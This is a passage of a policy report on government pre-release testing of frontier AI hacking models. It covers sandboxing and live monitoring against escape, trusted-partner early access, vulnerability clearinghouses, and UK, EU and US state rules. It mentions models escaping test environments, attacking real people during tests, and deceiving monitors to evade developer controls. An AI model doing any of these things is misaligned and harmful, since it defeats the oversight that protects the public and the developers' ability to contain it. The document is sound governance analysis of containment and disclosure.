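- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts that may turn out to be false.
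- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Nobody has reported whether NSA follows these rules. An isolated classified network would protect the public better than AISI's set-up did, but a model that broke out of its test on such a network would be among classified systems, so testers also have to seal the test off from the rest of the network. If the live monitor is an AI model, it will need some of the network's scarce chips. Someone with a clearance and the authority to stop a run also has to be available at night. Reportedly, no single office runs the government's review, so the two sides should name that person before the first test.

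With these precautions, set-up seems likely to take longer than four days. Testers can check in advance that the tasks have solutions, but they have to repeat the escape test with the new model, which may find a way out that its predecessor missed. Anthropic recommends a long escape test if the evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

An incident could also use up the whole 30-day testing period. AISI's riskiest hacking tests stopped for about two months after one. The access agreement should specify whether the 30 days keep running while testers investigate, and whether the developer may release the model to partners before they finish.

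## Choosing trusted partners and releasing in stages

When the government's access period ends, the developer can give the model to other trusted partners before releasing it to the public. This is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses in their systems while attackers still lack an equally strong tool. For example, early access could give a power grid operator a few months to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals can use a similar model to look for them.

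AI companies also run a related kind of scheme called trusted access. It gives verified security workers more help from a model by letting them use it with fewer safeguards, often when it is already on sale. Trusted partners, by contrast, get a model before the public does.

### What a head start depends on

Early access helps only if defenders can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers can exploit it. Someone has to check each finding, because some of the flaws that models report turn out to be harmless or imaginary. A hospital that discovers a flaw in its patient-record system usually can't rewrite the program and has to wait for the vendor to fix it. Customers then have to install the patch, and once it is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to identify the flaw.

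Attackers also have to remain without a comparable model. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, while using about a third of the output tokens.

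Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the best public figures on the speed of repairs. By 22 May, the company had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. That left about 1,280 known serious flaws without a known patch.

Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A small project that could work on only one such bug at a time would fix about six in 90 days.

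Anthropic gave some reassuring explanations. People who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. The company had probably also missed some patches released without a public notice. But it acknowledged that the security system was already overloaded.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access is therefore probably worth most to organisations that own their code, employ people to repair it and can send updates straight to their customers. Others may struggle even with early access. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP expect attackers with AI to outpace patching in the near term.

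### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview in April, but the announcement does not name them.

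On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its partner programme, for a total of roughly 200. The new members expanded the programme's coverage of the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

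Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to stage test attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, 25 times the $4 million it donated to open-source security groups that support the people who fix open-source code. Members could also use the credits to write patches. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits to help open-source developers repair flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

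By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

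Most of these figures come from Anthropic or its partners. The company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects was checked more independently, because outside security firms reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. People had to spend time finding out that the other 38% were less urgent than the model's rating suggested.

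In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. He also rejected the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies. It noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, but still considered AI tools very useful for finding flaws. Glasswing led to repairs, but outsiders can't tell how many depended on early access to Mythos.

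The head start also varied in length. The first members had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, while those that joined on 2 June had a week at most. Because Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking, the newer members' advantage over attackers depended mostly on those safeguards continuing to work.

Anthropic set no end date for Glasswing. On 6 October it announced that existing members would move into the top level of a larger trusted-access scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels, all of which include Mythos models:

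- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks. It allows up to 75 users, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- Specialized Access covers test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target time.

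Every level bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Approval covers only independent bug-hunting and work on the applicant's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do so that it can spot misuse.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence

OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and now operates under the name Daybreak. Defenders want it because the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 can obstruct legitimate security work. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a repair works. The ordinary version flags the chat as a possible security risk or refuses. Because an attacker could send the same request, OpenAI has to consider who is asking as well as what they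 ask for.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security skills and the defensive work it plans. Approval is not automatic. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could improve security beyond its own systems, which favours a company that maintains widely used software over one that only wants to protect itself.

Verified users get fewer refusals on approved tasks, but safeguards against real-world harm stay on. SecurityBrief UK reports that a smaller group, subject to stricter verification and monitoring, can use a model that OpenAI trained to be more permissive. Individuals in that group must turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead attest that their logins resist phishing. Organisations can use this access only for internal work, not in products for customers.

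The scheme has no fixed end. A preview of a few weeks would be too short, because security teams need to test repairs for as long as people keep finding flaws.

### The GPT-5.6 limited preview

In June OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), ONCD and the White House science office asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

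The preview began on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the number of partner organisations at around 20, which OpenAI did not name. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve customers case by case. OpenAI itself wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which sounds weaker than needing approval.

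The partners used the model through Codex and OpenAI's API. The safeguards stayed on, and OpenAI warned that they might block some legitimate work. OpenAI wanted to learn whether honest users could still do their jobs, which cooperative companies can test well. These companies are less useful for testing whether criminals could get past the safeguards, so OpenAI also had outside specialists continue to attack the safeguards during the preview.

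Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the approval followed technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Altman said the company had made many changes during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July.

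The preview lasted 13 days. At the pace of open-source repairs in Glasswing, maintainers would only just have been finishing patches for flaws that partners reported on the first day. Twenty organisations could have fixed some of their own code, but the preview was too short and too small to give defenders generally much of a lead. It probably helped officials more, by giving them time to examine the model. TechSpot's account supports this, since the administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

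| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's trusted access | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Approved individuals and organisations | About 20 organisations |
| Entry | Important code and adequate security | Identity, purpose and security skills | Reported government approval |
| Limits | Defensive work on own and open-source code | Internal work, with some safeguards on | Ordinary safeguards on |
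| Duration | Six months, then part of a larger scheme | No fixed end | 13 days |
| Reported results | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by 22 May | Fewer refusals on approved tasks | Broad launch after changes during talks |

### The government's part in the choice

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners. The Federal Register text lets developers "collaborate" with the government on the choice but sets no rule for disagreements, such as when a developer wants to include a German software company and officials object. The developer could leave the voluntary scheme, but Commerce might respond with export controls.

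It is also unclear whether the two sides choose partners separately for each model. Axios reported in August that the framework was supposed to specify which partners would get early access, which could mean a standing list. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Some reports suggest that the government has a larger role than the order implies. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's source as saying that the new clearinghouse for software flaws would put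 the White House in charge of approving companies. The official announcement of the clearinghouse does not mention this power, so the claim needs better evidence.

Anthropic's current rules mention the US government only in connection with Specialized Access, which suggests that officials don't vet every user of a powerful hacking model. But these rules apply to models Anthropic has already released, and officials may want more control over an unreleased one.

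The number of organisations with early access is also easy to misunderstand. A figure of about 100 probably comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which reported on 26 June that the government had cleared more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Lutnick had listed them in an annex to a letter. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) repeats the number. But according to GovConWire, the Commerce Department did not specify how many organisations would get access or how it had chosen them.

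The figure therefore counts exemptions from the export controls on one model, and Lutnick lifted those controls four days later. It doesn't show how many of those institutions used Mythos 5, and it can't be a count of partners under the framework, because officials didn't finish the framework until August. No reliable public count of those partners exists.

### Whom to choose

The most useful partners are often the companies that write software, even when the aim is to protect the organisations that run it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same patient-record system. If each hospital searched it with the model, the vendor would receive 1,000 overlapping sets of reports. With access to the model, the vendor could instead find each flaw once and send every hospital the same patch. Operators are better placed to find faults in their own network setup, such as an old server that someone forgot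 to disconnect.

This matters for the rural hospitals and community banks that the order directs CISA to help, though the order does not promise them early access. A rural hospital with one IT worker would probably gain little from a raw model and a list of 300 possible flaws, but it could gain more from a security firm that uses the model on its behalf. Anthropic already allows approved firms to do this, provided their staff review the results and the customer never operates the model.

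Keeping the list of partners short reduces the risk of a security breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of letting an intruder use its access during a preview. The chance that at least one partner does so is about 10% with 20 partners and about 63% with 200. The developer can cut off a stolen account, so the damage would usually be smaller than if someone stole the weights, but an intruder might find valuable flaws before anyone noticed.

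Developers can reduce the risk by requiring phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks. These requirements tend to exclude small organisations, including some volunteer projects whose code is widely used. A developer could still help these projects by scanning their code itself and sending the maintainers the results, as Anthropic did.

Nationality is harder to handle. Glasswing's expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, while the June list for Mythos 5 contained only American institutions. Semafor reported that officials had worried that some partners, including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China. A purely American list would be easier to defend politically, but American hospitals and utilities also run software from abroad. Screening companies by who owns and controls them would make more sense than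 excluding every foreign one.

The June exemption sensibly covered the foreign staff of approved organisations, so a bank did not have to keep its Indian or Canadian engineers away from the model.

Competitors are hard to leave out of a trusted partner programme. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models, but they also run a large part of the world's software and data centres, so excluding them from Glasswing would have left many important systems unexamined. Including competitors lets them study a rival's best model early, so a developer will want a contract that forbids them from training on the model's answers, and some monitoring to enforce it.

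Early access can also distort competition among the partners. A security company that sells the first product built on a new model has an advantage over one that gets access three months later. The developer may be tempted to favour its biggest customers, which gives the government a legitimate reason to help choose partners, although officials may also have favourites.

Allied governments are the most politically sensitive candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had joined Glasswing. A month later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*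 (2026) reported that by September the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models even with British testers.

Giving American systems a head start over allied ones appeals to an American president, but it also creates security risks. An attacker who breaks into an ally's network may find American secrets or a route into American systems. Allies that are excluded may also be less willing to share what they know about attackers.

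### Published criteria and private lists

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the directors of NSA and CISA. Organisations would qualify based on what they do. For example, a criterion might admit any company whose software runs in at least 500 hospitals and which can send out an urgent patch within a week. A company that met the criteria but wasn't admitted could then cite them when asking why.

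Anthropic's trusted-access scheme shows that publishing criteria is practical. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither can offer other evidence, such as two certified testers and a client reference. Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days. Anthropic still decides each case, but applicants know what to prepare. Companies that want to become trusted partners under the order lack this information.

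Fear of political favouritism makes published rules more important. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who delays one company's model but approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. The Center offers no evidence that officials have chosen partners this way. If they did, the favouritism would be very hard to notice without a published list of partners and published criteria.

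Developers and their partners have good reasons to keep some partners' names private. With a list of partners, hackers would know which companies to break into to get the model. The list might also show that a particular utility was searching for flaws it had not yet fixed. Some organisations would refuse to join if it made them a target, and a company may have commercial reasons to hide which AI supplier it uses.

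These reasons don't apply to the criteria. They also weaken over time, since a list of early users is much less useful to a thief once the model is on general sale. Officials could publish the criteria at the start, the number of partners in each sector during the preview, and most of the names a few months after release, withholding only those of partners with a continuing security problem. A developer can also protect itself by keeping a written record of the reasons for each choice, including any names that officials added or removed.

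### The clearinghouse

If 200 organisations search the same popular software with the same model, they will find many of the same flaws. The clearinghouse that the order created, run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, should reduce this duplication. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how Gold Eagle fits into the existing system. Suppose a bank uses an early model to find a flaw in a database program made by another company. Its report might travel like this:

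1. The bank sends the finding to Gold Eagle.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real, merges the report with any duplicates and decides how urgent it is.
3. It notifies the database company through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already uses for such reports.
4. The company writes a patch.
5. Gold Eagle helps to get information about the flaw and the repair to government agencies and operators that use the database.

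People who find a flaw without AI should keep reporting it directly through VINCE. A company that finds an intruder in its network should use the normal channels for reporting incidents.

Merging duplicates could save maintainers a lot of time, and ranking the flaws would help them fix the worst ones first. But the clearinghouse can't write every patch or make a hospital install one. It will help most if it sends overloaded projects fewer, better reports, ideally with a tested patch attached.

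Gold Eagle also needs companies to trust it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether companies will share what they find. A central store of unpatched flaws would be a very valuable target for foreign hackers. Partners may also worry that the NSA, part of one of the departments in charge, could use a flaw for spying before the vendor fixes it. They should ask for written rules on who can see a report and how soon the vendor will hear about it.

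Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that, at the launch, the government had not explained how companies would join or how it would protect sensitive reports. It also expects that banking regulators may eventually refer to Gold Eagle in their guidance. A bank that received a warning and was slow to act might then have to explain the delay to its supervisor.

Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers what they send. That law protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. If the law doesn't cover a report, the company would need protection in the terms on which it joins.

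### What only general release can test

A preview leaves most defenders out. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, and 200 partners are a tiny fraction of that number. OpenAI similarly objected that restrictions like those on its own preview keep the best tools from cyber defenders and partners around the world.

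General release also brings in people whom neither the company nor the government would have thought to invite. A student may try a strange prompt, and a critic can run the same task on a cheaper model to see whether the expensive one is better. Partners have less reason to publish unwelcome results, because they depend on the developer for continued access. Schneier criticised Anthropic's figures in May but couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview to check them.

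The disadvantage is that attackers can experiment too. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't undo a break-in that has already happened. In the long term, general release with strong safeguards and fuller access for verified defenders seems better than limiting each model to a small group. There is still a case for a short preview when a new model is much better at hacking than any already on sale.

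Long previews also make it harder for American developers to compete. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that restricting access undermines the president's strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can hack as well as those models, but American restrictions don't protect anyone from a foreign model that can. Developers and officials should therefore agree on an end date before a preview begins and extend it only for a specific reason, such as a dangerous flaw that a vendor needs another week to patch.

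## Fitting in tests by other governments

Other governments may also test a model that is due for the American access period. Leading developers have let UK AISI test their models before release, and the European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for general-purpose models sold there. The June order mentions neither. Three groups of testers could want access to the same model in the same month, and the developer may be unable to tell one group what another has found.

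### The request to test in the United States first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic wrote that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. It did not say whether officials had asked it to exclude the British.

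OpenAI was still sharing its models at that point, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. The Cabinet Office avoided a public quarrel, saying only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), however, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain had already failed in June to get an exemption from the export controls on Anthropic's models.

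On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) is the fullest summary. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Since officials from both governments described the request, there is little doubt that ONCD made it.

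The companies' response is less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing Mythos 5.1, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to that model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had held those models back.

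The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to assess. AISI had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it had tested Astra. If American testers saw both models first, the policy only affected the order of testing and did the British little harm. But AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

The security argument for going first is fairly weak. Giving AISI a model to test doesn't give it to people who attack American hospitals. Every extra group with access adds some risk of a leak, and AISI had just reported that models in its tests had attacked real people. But none of the reports cites that incident as a reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents.

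The incident limited what AISI lost. Its riskiest hacking tests were paused for most of September, so it could not have run them on a new model anyway. But it could still have tested safeguards, or dangers other than hacking.

### The reversal and what has happened since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, in a summary the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over the British government's plans to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

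Reuters and Politico described the original request slightly differently. Reuters reported that the companies were asked not to share models with AISI before release, while Politico reported that they were asked to wait until American agencies had finished testing. The effect is the same if American testing lasts until launch. If it ends two weeks earlier, only Politico's version leaves AISI time to do anything useful before the launch.

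Later tests support the report of a reversal. AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On 2 December it published findings from its pre-release testing, including results for a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had not yet released. Both companies were therefore giving the institute early access again by December. Nobody has reported whether American agencies had those models first. The White House has not published a policy on this, so officials could make the same request before the next launch.

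### British access depends on goodwill

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which appeared the day after the Telegraph's report, says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. The institute hopes instead to develop good practice with them that could later inform formal standards. At the United Nations on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had committed Britain to work towards such standards.

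A developer that withholds a model from AISI doesn't break British law, though it may be going back on a promise. It also loses the help of skilled testers. The public loses more, because AISI publishes results for named models, while its American counterpart has stopped publishing research. If AISI doesn't test a model, there may be no public government evaluation of it.

A developer should also ask who else might receive its information. The AI Security Institute agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. Neither announcement mentions passing on access to unreleased models. Still, a developer that has promised American officials to keep a model confidential should have its British agreement prohibit passing on access to the model or unpublished results.

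### What European law requires

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to developers of models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 calculations. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

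The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a signatory tests the model itself and also has qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The signatory also writes a report for the AI Office that describes the model, the tests and the reasons for releasing it.

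For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish whether a developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. For an evaluation, it can require access through an API, the connection that software uses to reach a model, or by other technical means, including source code.

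A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

The EU AI Act does not give the AI Office routine access to every model before launch. European officials normally get a report, and can demand access to the model later if they need it.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
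|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, though officials have pointed to export controls | Voluntary | Binding Act with fines, and a voluntary code |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Before release, for as long as the two sides agree | Early notice, a report by market release, access on demand |
| Secrecy | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Private access terms and some private tasks | Public rules, with protection for trade secrets |
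| Publication | No duty to publish results | AISI publishes many results | The developer publishes a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risks |

The American arrangement is only slightly more formal than the British one. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, so they are probably still not binding. Of the three, only the European duties carry a fine. But a developer may fear an American request more, because the US government has already forced a model off the market.

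### A workable order

The European notice comes first, because a developer usually knows how much computing power a training run will use before the run ends. It could reach the Commission months before NSA sees the model. The notice is mainly about computing power, so it needn't reveal anything about hacking.

The American and British tests are harder to fit together. In the invented schedule for the 30 days, American testers finish their tests 15 days before the release to partners and their report 12 days before. AISI would get 14 days if it had to wait for the tests to end, or 11 if it had to wait for the report. Four days of set-up would leave ten or seven days for testing, and the developer would have almost no time to fix any problems AISI found.

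If AISI has to wait until the partners get the model, its testing time depends on how long the preview lasts. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less than half the roughly 28 calendar days that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

Testing in parallel is better. Both governments would get the same frozen version 30 days before the partner release, and engineers could fix the faults from both sets of tests together. This needs more of the developer's staff, since two groups of testers will ask for help in the same week. But the British and American institutes have worked this way before, when they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The developer can also have AISI connect its tools to an older model in advance. Then, if American officials ask to go first again, AISI won't spend four of its remaining days on set-up.

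The June order doesn't clearly rule this out. It lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" but doesn't require that access to be exclusive. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, giving it the model would arguably end the American period early. If it is simply another tester, the order doesn't affect when it starts testing. The official who spoke to Politico seemed to regard the British as partners, so a developer should get a written answer on AISI's status before promising it a date.

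The developer also has to schedule the independent evaluation under the European code. The code does not seem to reserve this work for European or private organisations, so AISI's tests might count, which would save a separate round. The developer should ask the AI Office before relying on this. The NSA's tests are a poor candidate because the AI Office would probably not be allowed to see the results.

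The last step is the report to the AI Office, which may be due earlier than developers expect. The Act's duties depend on when a model reaches the European market, and supplying it for free can count as reaching the market if done as part of a business activity. If a German power company is among the trusted partners, the report is therefore probably due when the preview starts, which could be weeks before general release. The code allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report.

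A developer could postpone the European duty by choosing only American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. That would also please officials who want American systems secured first, but European defenders would get the model no earlier than everyone else.

### When one government's secret is another's business

The NSA's score for a model is the kind of evidence the AI Office would want in a report on hacking risk. The European code lets signatories redact the report where national security law requires it, so a developer can leave out a classified score.

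The exception is less clearly useful for information that is confidential but unclassified. American testers might find an unclassified way past a model's safeguards, and the access agreement might forbid the developer to disclose it. The agreement is a contract or a memorandum, so a promise in it isn't obviously a requirement of national security law. Reporting the weakness to the AI Office would break the developer's agreement with the US government, but omitting it may leave the report incomplete.

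The developer can avoid much of this by negotiating an exception for disclosures that other laws require. It can also base the European report on its own tests, including a similar attack, since a company's measurements of its own model are normally unclassified. But an engineer who has seen the classified attack shouldn't design the unclassified one, since the design might reveal classified information.

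A direct demand from the Commission would be harder to handle. An employee who handed over classified results could go to prison in the United States, but the company could be fined in Europe for withholding them. The developer should tell the Commission that American law prevents it from answering in full, and offer access to the model so that European experts can run their own tests. Under export controls like those of June, it would need a licence to offer that access.

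Incidents leave less time to negotiate, because the code gives a developer five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as theft of the weights. If the US government kept a copy after the testing period and someone stole it from a classified network, American officials might classify the details or not tell the developer. This is another reason to insist that the government delete its copy. The developer may also have to report some incidents to both the AI Office and the US government. Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

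Parallel testing causes a smaller problem of the same kind with the British. If NSA finds a secret way past a filter, the developer may change the filter halfway through AISI's tests without being able to explain why. AISI would then have results for two different sets of safeguards. The developer can at least number each version and tell AISI when it changes, which reveals nothing about the attack. NSA could also send the finding directly to British officials with the right clearances, as the two governments have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s. The AI Office has no comparably close link to NSA.

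## What may be published and who can check the process

When a developer starts selling a model that the government has tested, it can usually publish its own measurements, but not a classified score, the threshold or the secret tasks. The access agreement probably determines what else it may tell customers about the government's tests, including whether it may name the agencies, give the dates or mention that NSA designated the model.

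### What a developer can say

Companies have disclosed different things about this year's models. Anthropic named the US government and UK AISI among the testers of Fable 5's safeguards and summarised what they found. OpenAI said it had told the government who was in the GPT-5.6 preview. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. None of these statements includes a score from an American agency.

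Outsiders also can't check how fairly a company summarises what testers told it. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers praised Fable 5's new safeguards, but if they also had reservations, only they and the company would know.

A useful system card would state which version of the model the government tested, the test dates, the agencies involved and any later changes. It would report the developer's own results separately. It should not claim that the model "passed", because a score below NSA's threshold is no evidence that the model's safeguards work.

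California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, already requires some disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so evidence that a model can break into a company's network by itself is clearly relevant.

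The law lets a developer remove whatever it must to protect national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore state that the government tested the model's hacking ability and that the results are classified, unless officials had also made the existence of the test secret.

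SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even a literally true statement might break the law, for example if a developer knew that NSA had designated its model but wrote only that "government testing found no unexpected risks".

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both laws with an early federal draft. Unlike the draft, the state laws treat a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as an incident. California makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but hacking tests usually have a different aim. A developer may therefore have to report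 a model that deceives its monitors during a hacking test on the developer's own servers. The public won't see the report, because California exempts these reports from records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

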